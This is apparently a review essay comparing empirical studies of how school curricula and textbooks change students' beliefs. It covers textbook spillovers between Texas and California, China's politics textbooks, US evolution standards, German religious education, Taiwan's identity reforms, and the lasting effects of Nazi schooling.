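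Adukia and Harrison did not detect a spillover in science. They suggest this is because California, like many other states, adopted the Next Generation Science Standards in 2013 and Texas did not. That would also help explain why the two states' science books have grown less alike over time, while their social studies books have grown more alike. But the science estimate is about as large as the one for social studies and much less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 6.7 words per 1,000, so there could be a substantial spillover or none.

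The spillover might also reflect a wider trend. If words such as "digital" were becoming more common in textbooks everywhere, the other state's books would have gained them without any influence from the revised standards. To check, Adukia and Harrison repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random words from the same state's standards for other subjects. The real spillovers were larger than this benchmark overall, and also in reading and social studies separately. This makes a general trend in school vocabulary a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a trend within one subject, such as a growing interest in cities among historians. The test also uses only one revision of standards per subject and counts words regardless of context, so "abolitionist" counts equally in an admiring passage and a hostile one. It is decent evidence that topics spread between states, but it provides little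 evidence on whether viewpoints do.

### Topics that publishers may avoid

Chilling effects are harder to test, because states often discourage a topic without formally banning it. As a case study, Adukia and Harrison looked for discussion of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. They found none in the Texas books, and none in the California books until after 2011, when a state law required social studies classes to cover these groups' contributions. A third-grade book then included a section on "California Heroes" such as Harvey Milk, a gay political leader.

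This is consistent with publishers avoiding the topic for fear of losing sales in states such as Texas, but the evidence is a single page from California, and there are other explanations. Publishers may have thought the topic unsuitable for eight-year-olds, or California's own schools may not have asked for it. Even after the law passed, the school board in Temecula, California, rejected a state-approved program because it mentioned Milk, and gave way only under pressure from the state. Texas also had no clear ban on such history. The law that Adukia and Harrison cite is about materials on HIV and AIDS. A better test would be whether the topic appeared in other states' books after a large state dropped a ban.

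### Why a newspaper found larger differences

In 2020 the New York Times published Dana Goldstein's textbook comparison, *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories*. Goldstein read nearly 5,000 pages of eighth- and eleventh-grade American history textbooks and found marked differences between Texas and California, according to the public radio station HPPR. For example, the California edition of McGraw Hill's eighth-grade book has a note beside the Second Amendment explaining that later court rulings allowed some gun regulations, while the Texas edition leaves that space blank.

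Some Texas books also criticized writers of the Harlem Renaissance, a Black cultural movement of the 1920s. Goldstein traced this to a 2010 compromise in which conservatives and liberals on the state board agreed that students could learn about such movements if they heard both positives and negatives. Texas has since dropped the requirement, but schools may use the books for a decade or more.

Goldstein's findings are consistent with those of Adukia and Harrison. Goldstein looked only at American history and at older students, whose books cover contested subjects in more detail. The methods differ too. Suppose a publisher changes 12 pages of a 600-page book for Texas. An average over all pages will show hardly any difference, because 98% of them are identical. A reporter who compares the editions side by side will find the 12 changed pages, perhaps all on guns, race or religion.

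Goldstein's account of how publishers make these books supports this explanation. Academics write a national version, and the publisher then adapts it for large states and districts without involving the authors. State or district reviewers ask for further changes. This process resembles Adukia and Harrison's model, in which books share a common base with a few paid-for alterations.

The average over all pages better shows whether students read similar books, but the altered pages may matter more for values, since they are where the states disagree. Because Goldstein was looking for differences, the examples cannot show how common differences are. Neither comparison can show whether the differences affect what students believe.

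### Texas in 2026

Texas has now adopted standards that will be hard for a national textbook to meet. In September 2025, its board voted 8–7 for a social studies plan with more Texas and US history and less on the rest of the world (The Texas Tribune, 2025). On June 26, 2026, it adopted detailed standards for kindergarten through eighth grade, which take effect in the 2030–31 school year (Schwartz, 2026, *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences*). Third graders, for example, will have to describe how Christian beliefs helped shape American ideas about equality. The board approved the high school standards by September 4 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*).

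The order of topics may matter more to publishers than the religious content that press coverage has concentrated on. Most states introduce subjects in elementary school and return to them later in more depth. Texas will instead go through history once, from prehistory in third grade to the twentieth century in seventh, followed by a year on Texas and the United States. Fifth grade will cover 1500 to 1800. A publisher can add a page on Moses to a national fifth-grade book but can't easily rearrange the whole series.

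This could weaken Texas's influence on other states' books. Schwartz quotes Mark Chancey, a scholar of religion, who says that what happens in Texas has traditionally affected what ends up in textbooks. But in Adukia and Harrison's model, that influence depends on publishers putting Texas's requirements into a book they also sell elsewhere. Publishers have less reason to do that if Texas needs a separate series. South Dakota recently adopted standards with an unusual structure, and ended up paying one company to supply materials to its schools.

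Texas could also write the books itself. It already has a state-developed reading program, Bluebonnet Learning, but in February 2026 the board approved about 4,200 edits and corrections to it (Sheffield, 2026, *SBOE special-called meeting highlights philosophical divides*). A state-written social studies program would probably make books more alike within Texas and less like those in other states, much as the Southern editions did a century ago.

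Other states may join Texas, though. Mandy Drogin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that campaigned for the standards, told Schwartz that many states are watching and that she hopes they will follow. If several large states adopt the same sequence, publishers could sell one series to all of them and another to the rest of the country.

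## How far do curricula change what students believe?

Reforms in China, the United States and Germany changed some of what students believed, usually modestly and mostly on the subject taught. Each reform reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare students of almost the same age who had studied different curricula. These comparisons give stronger evidence than Langton and Jennings's comparison of American students who had and had not taken civics, since those two groups may have differed in other ways.

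### China's new politics textbooks

When a Chinese province adopted the new high school politics textbooks, only students starting high school that year used them. Students one year ahead kept the old books for all three years and took a university entrance exam on the old material. In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues showed students at Peking University pictures of the covers, and around 94% picked the book they should have used, given their home province and the year they started high school.

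The new books put more emphasis on the rule of law and China's own version of democracy. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, but a new section warned that political participation without the Communist Party's leadership would be disorderly. The economics volume praised state-owned companies and linked unregulated markets to waste, instability and widening income gaps.

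Cantoni and colleagues isolated the effect of the new books by comparing provinces that introduced them in different years. Suppose one province introduced them in 2008 and another in 2010. In the first, average trust in officials is 3.0 out of 5 among students who started high school in 2007 and 3.3 among those who started in 2008. In the second, where both groups used the old books, the averages are 3.1 and 3.2. The new books can't explain the second province's rise of 0.1, so their estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The researchers made this kind of comparison across 29 provinces at once. In 13 of them, the survey included students from both curricula.

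The provinces did not adopt the books in random order, and richer ones tended to go first. But lasting differences between provinces cancel out because the calculation compares each province's students with slightly older students from the same province. The method would mislead only if something else changed the attitudes of one year's entrants, but not the previous year's, in the same places and years as the textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues also found almost no sign that attitudes were already shifting before the books arrived.

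Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more skeptical of free markets and of ordinary people's ability to judge who would lead well. These attitudes moved by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of this size moves a student from the middle of the group that used the old books to above 54 to 58% of that group.

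On the median question, the new books persuaded 8% of the students who did not already hold the intended view. The rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions.

The government had less success with identity and the environment. It wanted students to feel more strongly Chinese and to see ethnic minorities as part of the same nation, but neither attitude changed significantly. Support for environmental protection fell slightly, though this may be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted.

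The evidence on behavior is mixed. Students who used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their greater skepticism of markets. Their political activity did not change significantly, but students have few chances to vote. In a separate survey of educated adults in mainland China, people who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. That is only a correlation, so it's weak evidence that the textbooks will prevent protests.

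### Approved answers and an unusual university

Cantoni and colleagues had further reasons to think that students were not just reciting approved answers. The survey was confidential, and many students criticized the authorities. About 65% rated their trust in local government 3 or below on the five-point scale, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. Risk-averse students, who had more reason to be careful, did not respond differently to the new curriculum. Students could still have raised each answer by a point, but the results on the environment are better evidence against that. The new books clearly told students to be environmentally friendly, and their answers did not shift that way.

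Peking University is one of China's most selective universities, so its students had probably learned the textbooks unusually well. That could make the effect larger there than elsewhere. But the university also has a reputation for liberal students who criticize the government, and they may be harder to persuade. Cantoni and colleagues think their estimates may be lower bounds for other Chinese students, but no one knows which of these opposing biases is bigger.

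Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the online survey. A year later, the researchers approached 446 students who had not answered it, and 347 filled in a paper version. For 8 of the 12 groups of questions, the estimated effects among these students went in the same direction as in the online survey. The effects on trust in government and on views about bribery and markets were also similar in size. The effect on faith in ordinary people's judgment was quite different, so that part of the findings on democracy is less secure.

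### Evolution in American schools

American states set science standards for what public school students should learn. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their standards' coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) compares students who entered high school before and after these changes. It uses a score for each state's standards, from 0 for no evolution or a creationist treatment to 1 for very comprehensive coverage.

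Changes to state standards reflect local politics, but Arold argues that the exact year of a change is close to random. State boards of education make the decision, and their members serve terms of up to nine years, so a shift in public opinion may take a long and unpredictable time to affect the standards.

Arold matched the scores to a national science test and two surveys of adults:

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of going from 0 to 1 |
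|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions that students answered correctly at the end of high school | 32% | +5.8 percentage points |
| Adults who believe that humans developed from earlier animals | 58% | +33.3 points |
| Adults who work in the life sciences | about 0.15% | +0.035 points |

The effect on careers is tiny in absolute terms, about 3 or 4 extra people in every 10,000, but that is 23% of the average. Most of it comes from biology, the subject in which schools teach evolution.

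The effect on belief is large, but few students experience a change from 0 to 1, since the average score in the science test data was already 0.65. Arold calculates that if every state moved from average to highly comprehensive coverage, belief would rise by about a fifth, from 58% to about 70%.

The 33-point estimate is also imprecise. It comes from only about 1,800 adults, and the reported p-value of 0.003 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11 to 55 points. It's a little surprising that belief changed so much more than knowledge. Both results could be right, since a student can believe that humans evolved without being able to answer hard exam questions about how, but the true effect on belief may also be well below 33 points.

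Arold separately analyzed reforms that expanded and reduced coverage of evolution in state standards, using a method designed for reforms that start in different years. Reducing coverage clearly lowered knowledge of evolution, belief in it and the share of people working in the life sciences. Expanding coverage had small effects that were not statistically significant, although most became larger and significant when Arold left out people exposed to the most and least comprehensive standards. The evidence that states can lower belief in evolution by cutting coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can raise belief by adding it.

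### The end of compulsory religious education in Germany

West German schools used to teach far more religion than American schools teach evolution. High school graduates received about 1,000 hours of religious instruction, compared with about 240 hours of physics. Churches chose and certified the teachers, who taught Catholic or Protestant doctrine. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states let students take a nonreligious ethics course instead.

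*Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combined three surveys covering up to 58,000 adults. It compared people who started primary school before and after the reform, again using as a benchmark states that did not reform at the same time. The reform reduced adults' self-reported religiosity by 7% of a standard deviation. The share who called themselves rather or very religious fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 52.4%. Measured in standard deviations, churchgoing and church membership fell by similar amounts, and prayer by slightly less. Church members in Germany pay a church tax, so leaving the church saves them money.

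Most students did not switch to ethics. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the share taking ethics took 17 years to rise from 6% to 21%, and religious education remains the usual choice across western Germany. Arold and colleagues think the reform also affected students who stayed in religion classes. Competition from ethics may have encouraged schools to modernize those classes. Bavaria's Catholic curriculum, for example, did not mention non-Christian religions in 1967 but had a whole section on them in 1979. Having an official alternative may also have made it more acceptable not to be religious.

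The reform worked in several ways, so its total effect can't show how much a student would change by taking ethics instead of religion. Only about a fifth of students now take ethics, but multiplying the total effect by five wouldn't give the effect of that choice.

The German result is also less certain than the size of the sample suggests, because there were only eleven states to compare. Arold and colleagues randomly reassigned the reform years among the states 1,000 times. In almost a tenth of these reassignments, the estimated fall in religiosity was at least as large as the one estimated from the real reform years. But the estimated effect more than doubled when the researchers compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border, which should have been otherwise similar.

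### Are lessons more persuasive than television?

Cantoni and colleagues point out that some of their persuasion rates are much higher than those in studies of the media. The table includes two of the media studies they cite.

| Message | Outcome | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese politics textbooks | Median across outcomes | 8% |
| New Chinese politics textbooks | Trust in local government | 47% |
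| US evolution standards, from 0 to 1 | Belief in human evolution | 79% |
| End of compulsory religion in Germany | No longer rather or very religious | 6% |
| End of compulsory religion in Germany | No longer very religious | 20% |
| Fox News | Voting | 3–8% |
| Independent Russian television | Voting for opposition parties | 8% |
| Independent Russian television | Opposition to the pro-government party | 65% |

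The typical Chinese result is about the same as the top of the range for Fox News. A study of Serbian radio in Croatia found a persuasion rate of 4–5%. Chinese textbooks were clearly more persuasive than these broadcasts on some questions, but not on most. The Russian example shows that television can also be very persuasive on some questions.

The highest persuasion rate in the table, 79% for evolution, is the least realistic. It is the estimated effect of 33.3 points divided by the 42% of adults who did not believe in human evolution. Moving every state from average to highly comprehensive coverage of evolution would raise belief by about 12 points, for a persuasion rate of about 28%. That is still high, but it has the same wide margin of error as the original estimate.

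Persuasion rates also depend on where researchers draw the line between holding and not holding a view. The German reform has a rate of 6% if people who are at least rather religious count as religious, and 20% if only very religious people do. Cantoni and colleagues made a similar choice when they split graded answers at the median. A difference between 8% and 20% may therefore partly reflect how the researchers grouped the answers.

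The outcomes also differ, since the Fox News study measured votes and most of the Chinese outcomes are survey opinions. Someone can become more favorable to a party without changing their vote, so a study of voting will miss some persuasion that a survey would pick up. Students were also in school for years, so even a higher persuasion rate would not show that an hour of class is more persuasive than an hour of television.

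### Hours, exams, age and new facts

The German reform had the smallest effect on beliefs and the American reforms the largest, the reverse of their order in teaching hours. This suggests that hours of teaching aren't the main reason curricula change beliefs. Arold cites research finding that biology teachers in American public high schools spent an average of only 4.1 class hours on human evolution in 2007. But the German reform changed the content of value-oriented classes and kept their place in the timetable, so we can't use it to compare the effects of 1,000 hours of religion with none. More hours may matter within a subject even if they don't explain the differences between these reforms.

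Exams might also explain why students' attitudes changed, since students have to learn what the exam covers. All Chinese high school students take a test in politics, but it matters much less for those specializing in science. Cantoni and colleagues found similar effects among science students, except that their increase in skepticism toward markets was not statistically significant. The exam guidelines also included new material on sustainable development, but students did not become more environmentally minded. High stakes therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for changing attitudes, though exams may have encouraged teachers to cover the material.

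Young people may be easier to persuade than adults, which would make schools more influential than television. None of the three studies tests this, because each looks only at what people learned when they were young. Arold and colleagues got very similar results whether they classified people by the rules in force when they started primary school or secondary school. But the two definitions differ only for people who were in primary school when the reform began, so the similar results can't show at what age students were most open to influence.

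The Chinese results give some support to the idea that new facts persuade students better than telling them what to think or do. Students who had used the new books knew more about elections for village heads and People's Congresses. Learning that these elections exist gives students a good reason to think China is more democratic than they had assumed, even if they ignore the rest of the message. By contrast, much of the new material on identity and the environment was about students' duties or the attitudes they should adopt, and it had little effect.

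But the pattern has exceptions. The passages on markets were mostly argument, and they seem to have changed students' views. Cantoni and colleagues also note that the new books put little emphasis on the environment.

*Lessons from the Social Psychology of Evolution Warfare* (2010) argues that psychological, social and political forces are often strong enough to defeat even the most effective methods of teaching evolution. Arold's results by religious upbringing suggest where this is most likely. The effect was large for people raised as Mainline Protestants, whose views on evolution tend to be moderate, and smaller for people raised as Evangelicals, who often reject evolution, and for people raised without a religion, many of whom would have accepted it anyway.

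This fits the view that families limit what schools can do, but the Chinese study does not. Having parents in the Communist Party and following foreign media were each associated with different political attitudes, but neither significantly changed the effect of the textbooks. Chinese families may have cared less about a politics course than Evangelical families cared about evolution. The study may also have been too small to detect differences in the textbooks' effect.

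### Beyond the topic taught

Students' attitudes changed mostly on subjects close to what the lessons covered. The new Chinese textbooks raised trust in government officials, but not in banks, charities, foreign investors or people in general. American students who learned more about evolution did no better on other science topics. As adults they were no less religious, and their party identification and views on issues such as same-sex marriage did not change detectably. This is reassuring for religious parents who worry that evolution lessons will make their children lose their faith, although a survey of this size could miss a small effect.

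Religious education in Germany is meant to shape how people live, but students who left religion classes had to take ethics, which also taught values. Arold and colleagues found that the reform had no significant effect on trust, reciprocity, volunteering, willingness to take risks or satisfaction with democracy. If both courses made students equally willing to volunteer, switching between them would have no effect even if each course had a large one. The result suggests that ethics was a good substitute on these measures, but it doesn't show what would happen without either course.

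None of the three studies reports how people ranked their values. The Chinese survey came closest by asking students to choose the country's most important goal from growth, economic stability, order, a greater say for the people and environmental protection. In their main analysis, Cantoni and colleagues recorded only whether students chose the environment. A fuller analysis of the answers could show whether the textbooks made students put order above a greater say for the people.

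The German reform also affected behavior outside religion. Those affected were 1.5 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force, worked slightly longer hours and had 0.09 fewer children. Those with jobs also earned about 5% more, though this estimate is imprecise. Arold and colleagues suggest that less religious people may care more about material success, which would be a change in values. But people who go to church less also have more time to work, and those who leave the church keep more of their pay. Evidence on attitudes to work or family could help distinguish these explanations. An earlier version of the study reported results on gender roles and marriage, but the researchers now consider them too imprecise to support definite conclusions.

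## Do students become more alike, and does it last?

Most studies of curricula measure a change in the average, which doesn't show whether students became more alike. Two reforms in Taiwan had the same aim but seemingly opposite effects. After Taiwan introduced new textbooks in 1997, more students called themselves exclusively Taiwanese. After another reform in 2006, students felt both more Taiwanese and more Chinese.

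### Taiwan's 1997 textbooks

The government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war, and for decades its schools taught a Chinese national identity. In September 1997, students entering junior high school at about 13 received a new textbook series, *Knowing Taiwan*. The old history books had 16 pages on Taiwan and used "our country" sometimes for China and sometimes for Taiwan. The new history volume had 116 pages on Taiwan and treated its past as separate from China's.

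Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people born just before September 1984, who used the old textbooks, with people born from that month on, who used the new ones. Using a method called regression discontinuity, they fitted a trend line to each group's answers and measured the jump between the lines at the cutoff. People born in August and September 1984 grew up amid the same events, so the textbooks are the most likely cause of a jump.

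At ages 18 to 23, readers of the new books were 18 percentage points more likely to call themselves Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both. The share among readers of the old books was 61%. Using the unrounded figures, the persuasion rate is

f = 0.182/(1 − 0.608) = 46%.

This means the new books persuaded almost half of the students who would otherwise not have called themselves exclusively Taiwanese, compared with a median persuasion rate of 8% in the China study. But the Taiwanese estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of about 8 points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 34 points, so the persuasion rate could be anywhere from 5% to almost 90%.

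The effect appeared only among students who went on to academic high schools, whose rate rose by about 31 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that these students had memorized more of the books for the high school entrance exam. In China, by contrast, higher exam stakes seemed to make little difference.

The new books also had more effect in towns where fewer people already felt Taiwanese. Chen and colleagues identified these towns by their share of Hoklo people, the island's largest ethnic group and the one most likely to identify as Taiwanese. Taiwanese identity rose substantially in towns with a below-average Hoklo share and hardly changed in the others, so the books probably made the two kinds of town more alike. The books may have had less effect in heavily Hoklo towns partly because more students there would have identified as Taiwanese anyway.

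By about age 30, the difference between readers of the old and new books had largely disappeared. The table shows simple averages for people born within two years of the cutoff. These averages differ by less than the 18-point jump that Chen and colleagues estimated at the cutoff.

| Share calling themselves exclusively Taiwanese | Surveys in 2003–05 | Surveys in 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the old books | 61% | 79% |
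| Readers of the new books | 71% | 83% |

Readers of the new books kept their Taiwanese identity, and readers of the old books caught up, probably because Taiwanese society was moving the same way. If so, the new textbooks sped up a change that was coming anyway, and a survey of 30-year-olds alone would have suggested that the textbooks had no effect.

A stronger Taiwanese identity did not make students more likely to support independence or the parties that favor it. This may reflect fear of China's response. When survey respondents were asked to assume that independence would not lead to war, 13% of those who had read the old books strongly agreed with declaring it. The share was about 13 points higher among readers of the new books.

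### The 2006 reform

The 2006 reform changed history teaching in regular high schools, which prepare students for university. Before the reform, Taiwan's history took up less than half a semester. Afterward it got a full semester, followed by China's history, which was taught as the history of a foreign country. Vocational students kept the old curriculum, so Hong and Lyu could compare the change among regular students with the change among vocational students of the same age.

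In a 2013 survey, people rated how Taiwanese and how Chinese they felt, each from 0 to 10. The new curriculum raised the Taiwanese rating by 0.47 standard deviations and the Chinese rating by 0.39. Hong and Lyu found that the same people tended to report both identities strongly, rather than some students becoming more Taiwanese and others more Chinese, which would have driven them apart. The two ratings are usually negatively correlated (−0.29 on average), and the reform weakened this correlation. In a larger sample of 1,550 people surveyed between 2010 and 2020, those who had studied the new curriculum were also more likely to call themselves "both". This effect did not clearly fade within ten years.

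Survey evidence gives some support to Hong and Lyu's explanation that the reform prompted students to look for information about both identities. Students of the new curriculum were 12 points more likely to call national identity an important issue. They paid more attention to political messages from both the pro-mainland and pro-independence camps, but not to weather forecasts, so they were not simply following the media more closely.

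Results by city also fit this explanation. Taiwanese identity rose more in cities that leaned toward the mainland, and Chinese identity rose more in cities that leaned toward independence, as if students were learning about whichever side they knew less well. This would narrow the gap between cities, though the estimates are imprecise. Parents' origins and views made no clear difference, which suggests that resistance at home was not the main cause. But the media survey dates from 2015, about six years after the first of these students left high school, so it can't show whether seeking out information changed their identity or their identity led them to seek out information.

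Students of the new curriculum had more moderate political views. They were less supportive of declaring independence, even if it would not cause a war, and more supportive of economic cooperation with the mainland. Their views on unification changed little. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to abstain or vote for a candidate outside the two main camps.

Whether moderation makes voters more alike depends on the measure. Suppose two main camps each get 45% of the vote and a centrist gets 10%, and the centrist then rises to 20% by taking five points from each camp. Voters are now closer together on the political spectrum, but the chance that two randomly picked voters chose different candidates has risen from 59% to 64%.

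### The dispute over the 1997 result

Hong and Lyu doubt the 1997 finding. In a footnote, they report that the estimate changes sign when they use the optimal bandwidth, which would mean that the *Knowing Taiwan* books made students less likely to call themselves exclusively Taiwanese.

The bandwidth is the range of birth dates included on each side of the cutoff. A wide range brings in more people, but a straight trend line may fit them badly, and the misfit can look like a jump at the cutoff. A narrow range avoids most of this problem but includes fewer people, so chance affects the estimate more. Statisticians have formulas for the bandwidth that best balances these two errors, but Chen and colleagues instead chose 24 months on each side.

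They did test other choices. The estimate stayed about the same as they narrowed the range from 24 months to 12. It was 15 to 18 points, though less certain, when they looked only at people born within six months of the cutoff and used the same months in earlier years as a benchmark. When they moved the reform to each of 384 false dates, only four gave a larger effect. But leaving out people born from March to May 1984 cut the estimate to 13 points.

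These checks make it unlikely that the result is pure chance. But a large, reliable effect shouldn't turn negative under another reasonable bandwidth, and the sample is small. Hong and Lyu note that a typical Taiwanese survey includes only about 35 people from each school year, so the four school years and three surveys behind the 18-point estimate would provide about 400 people. Their own main survey has the same weakness, with only 59 people who had studied the 2006 curriculum.

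If both results are right, they may differ because the material was newer to students in 1997, though neither study tests this. Students that year went from a few pages on Taiwan to a whole volume. Students in 2006 had probably already studied Taiwan's history in junior high, so the high school course may have prompted them to think about their identity more than it taught them new facts.

### Why minorities can outlast a common curriculum

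In other countries, families and religious groups did much of the resisting. The model by Bisin and Verdier, in which a child keeps the parent's trait with probability d + (1 − d)q, helps explain when they succeed. Parents can raise d, their direct influence, by making more effort, up to the point where

(1 − q)ΔV = c′(d).

The right-hand side is the cost of raising d a little further. On the left, ΔV is how much the parent minds the child ending up with the other trait, and 1 − q is the other trait's share of the population. That share is large for parents in a minority, so they have more reason to make an effort.

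The next table starts with a minority of 10% and shows what happens after one generation.

| | Minority tries harder | Equal effort | Minority tries less |
|---|---|---|---|
| d for minority parents | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| d for majority parents | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Minority children who keep the trait | 91% | 55% | 37% |
| Majority children who switch to it | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Minority share in the next generation | 17.2% | 10% | 8.2% |

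If parents in both groups try equally hard, the minority loses almost half its children but gains the same number from the much larger majority. It survives if its parents try at least as hard as the majority's, and grows if they try harder. As it grows, its parents can try less hard, and each group's share of the population settles where both make the same effort. If one group's parents mind losing a child to the other group a quarter as much as the other group's parents do, the first group ends up with 20% of the population.

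Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, also show that everyone can end up with the same trait even when parents choose how hard to try to pass on their own. This can happen when a parent's teaching works only if the child also meets someone else with the trait, such as a teacher. Children in a small minority rarely do, so their parents have little reason to try.

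A trait can also be worth more when more people share it, as a language usually is. Parents in a minority then have less reason to pass their own trait on, and the minority may or may not survive. A government that closes a minority's schools could therefore assimilate its children if they no longer meet enough people who share the trait, or fail to if their parents pass the trait on themselves.

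### The American ban on German

Parents seem to have worked to preserve German identity when American states barred German from schools. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) studied the later lives of German Americans whose states had barred German from schools. They were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German Americans and give their children distinctively German names. These choices are good measures of identity because people made them years later, with no interviewer to please.

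In a set of slides, Fouka (2023) attributes this result to parents who opposed the policy and invested more in German culture at home, with their children's friends amplifying the effect. Fouka offers data on Sunday schools and German-language church services as direct evidence of this substitution. The marriage result fits Bisin and Verdier's *Beyond the Melting Pot*, in which minorities also search harder for spouses from their own group.

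Lleras-Muney and Shertzer found that English-only laws had very little effect on the average immigrant child's English, literacy, schooling or military service, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions. Immigrant children were becoming American quickly without the laws. The laws did improve English literacy among children in city centers and children whose parents were illiterate or spoke poor English.

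The two findings are compatible, because a school can teach a child English without making the child feel less German. Fouka looked at one group and at choices that express identity, whereas the other study mostly looked at skills across many groups. Military service is also a different outcome from volunteering, because it includes men who were drafted.

### Indonesia's state schools

Indonesia had a much larger backlash. Between 1973 and 1980, President Suharto's government built more than 61,000 primary schools with a single secular curriculum. *Religion, Education, and the State* (Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, 2025) compared districts that received more of these schools with districts that received fewer, and people who were young enough to attend them with people who were too old.

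Islamic organizations responded by building more schools in the same places, paid for with donations and religious endowments. They lost primary pupils to the state, but many graduates of the new state primary schools wanted to continue, and the state had too few secondary places, so Islamic secondary schools took them in. Overall, the state's building program made children more likely to attend an Islamic school at some point.

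Bazzi and colleagues find some evidence that new Islamic schools moved away from the state curriculum by teaching more religion, partly at the expense of the national language and the state ideology, Pancasila. Islamic schools could instead have moved closer to the state curriculum to win pupils back, as in Hotelling's argument about competing sellers. Like America's conservative Christian publishers, these schools had customers who wanted something different. When the government in effect banned the Islamic veil in state schools in 1982, Islamic schools became more attractive to girls from conservative families.

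People young enough to attend the new state schools became more religious, but they did not become more attached to Pancasila or use the national language more at home. Each additional state school per 1,000 children was associated with a 19% higher score on an index of religious practices such as praying five times a day and fasting. They were no more likely to want Islamic law, although that estimate is imprecise. They were more likely to read Arabic, and so were their children.

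Suharto's party also lost votes where the government built more schools. The loss was already there in 1977, ten years before the first pupils could vote, so it can't reflect what they learned. Religious adults may have turned against the party because they resented the program. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on religious practice, because elections under Suharto were not free and only one of them came before the program.

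Indonesia's program gave many children schooling they would not otherwise have had, and more schooling could change religious practice whatever the curriculum, so the program doesn't isolate the effect of textbooks. It does show that a government can lose control of what children learn even when it controls the content of its own schools.

### Nazi schooling and later antisemitism

Nazi Germany left families and religious groups much less room to offer an alternative. Racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to see what effects remained half a century later.

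The researchers counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews. Among people not born in the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. The rate was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s, after adjusting for education and other characteristics. Their average attitudes toward Jews were also more hostile, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

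People born in the 1920s also had more hostile attitudes on average, but committed antisemitism did not rise among the men. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical men had volunteered for units with very high casualties and died before the survey.

Nazi indoctrination had the largest effect where prejudice was already common. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier prejudice by votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites in places where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had won 10%. The indoctrination therefore widened the differences between places, whereas Taiwan's 1997 textbooks probably narrowed them.

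Voigtländer and Voth attribute the German pattern to people's readiness to accept claims that confirm what they already believe. Chen and colleagues think new information persuades people most when they know little about the subject, and they treat the conflict between the two findings as an open question. The findings may differ partly because the German towns had more room to change. Most young people in Taiwan already called themselves exclusively Taiwanese, which limited how much further that identity could spread in the towns where it was already strongest. Committed antisemites were a small minority everywhere in the German surveys, so their share could have risen substantially in any town.

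The share of the effect that came from school is uncertain. The density of radios, cinemas and Nazi party members did not predict where the effect was larger, which Voigtländer and Voth take as a sign that schools and youth organizations mattered more. But schools and youth organizations reached children everywhere, so there is no region without them to use as a comparison. People born in the 1930s also lived through war and defeat as children, which could also have shaped their views.

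The persistence is still remarkable, because public life in Germany after 1945 discouraged these beliefs. In Taiwan, by contrast, the difference between students disappeared when the rest of society moved toward the new textbooks. The parts of Germany where indoctrination had been most effective even had more antisemitism among people born after 1975, who had never attended a Nazi school.

### Which studies measured spread

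As in the China study, the main estimates in all these studies are changes in an average or a share. Hong and Lyu came closest to measuring spread directly, by testing whether students had split into two camps. But their test shows how the two identities combine within a person and doesn't measure how far apart people are.

The table shows the chance that two people picked at random give different answers to yes-or-no questions from four of the studies, including two from the previous section.

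| Study and answer | Share giving the answer | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: exclusively Taiwanese | from 61% to 79% | from 48% to 33% |
| Chen and colleagues: strongly for independence if it would not cause war | from 13% to 26% | from 23% to 38% |
| Voigtländer and Voth: committed antisemite | from 3.6% to 9.4% | from 7% to 17% |
| Arold: humans evolved, with much fuller coverage in every state | from 58% to 70% | from 49% to 42% |
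| Arold and colleagues: rather or very religious | from 52% to 50% | 50% before and after |

The *Knowing Taiwan* books seem to have made students more alike in identity but less alike in their enthusiasm for independence. Both changes were in the same political direction, but the identity was already common, while enthusiasm for independence was rare. Nazi schooling likewise made Germans less alike on the strictest measure of antisemitism, but this comes from surveys taken half a century later, and Germans may have been much more uniform in 1945.

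Differences between groups also shrank in some cases and grew in others. The American ban seems to have kept German Americans more separate from their neighbors than they would otherwise have been. In Indonesia, Muslims who grew up with the new state schools became less likely to use the national language at home, while non-Muslims changed less. Muslims already used it less, so the gap probably widened.

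Fouka's slides list clearer cases of education policy making people more alike, including nineteenth-century France (citing Blanc and Kubo) and twentieth-century Catalonia (citing Clots-Figueras and Masella). In Catalonia, schools that had taught only in Spanish began teaching in Catalan too, and students came to feel more Catalan, according to Chen and colleagues. That could make people within Catalonia more alike but less like other Spaniards, much as the Confederate campaign did for the American South.

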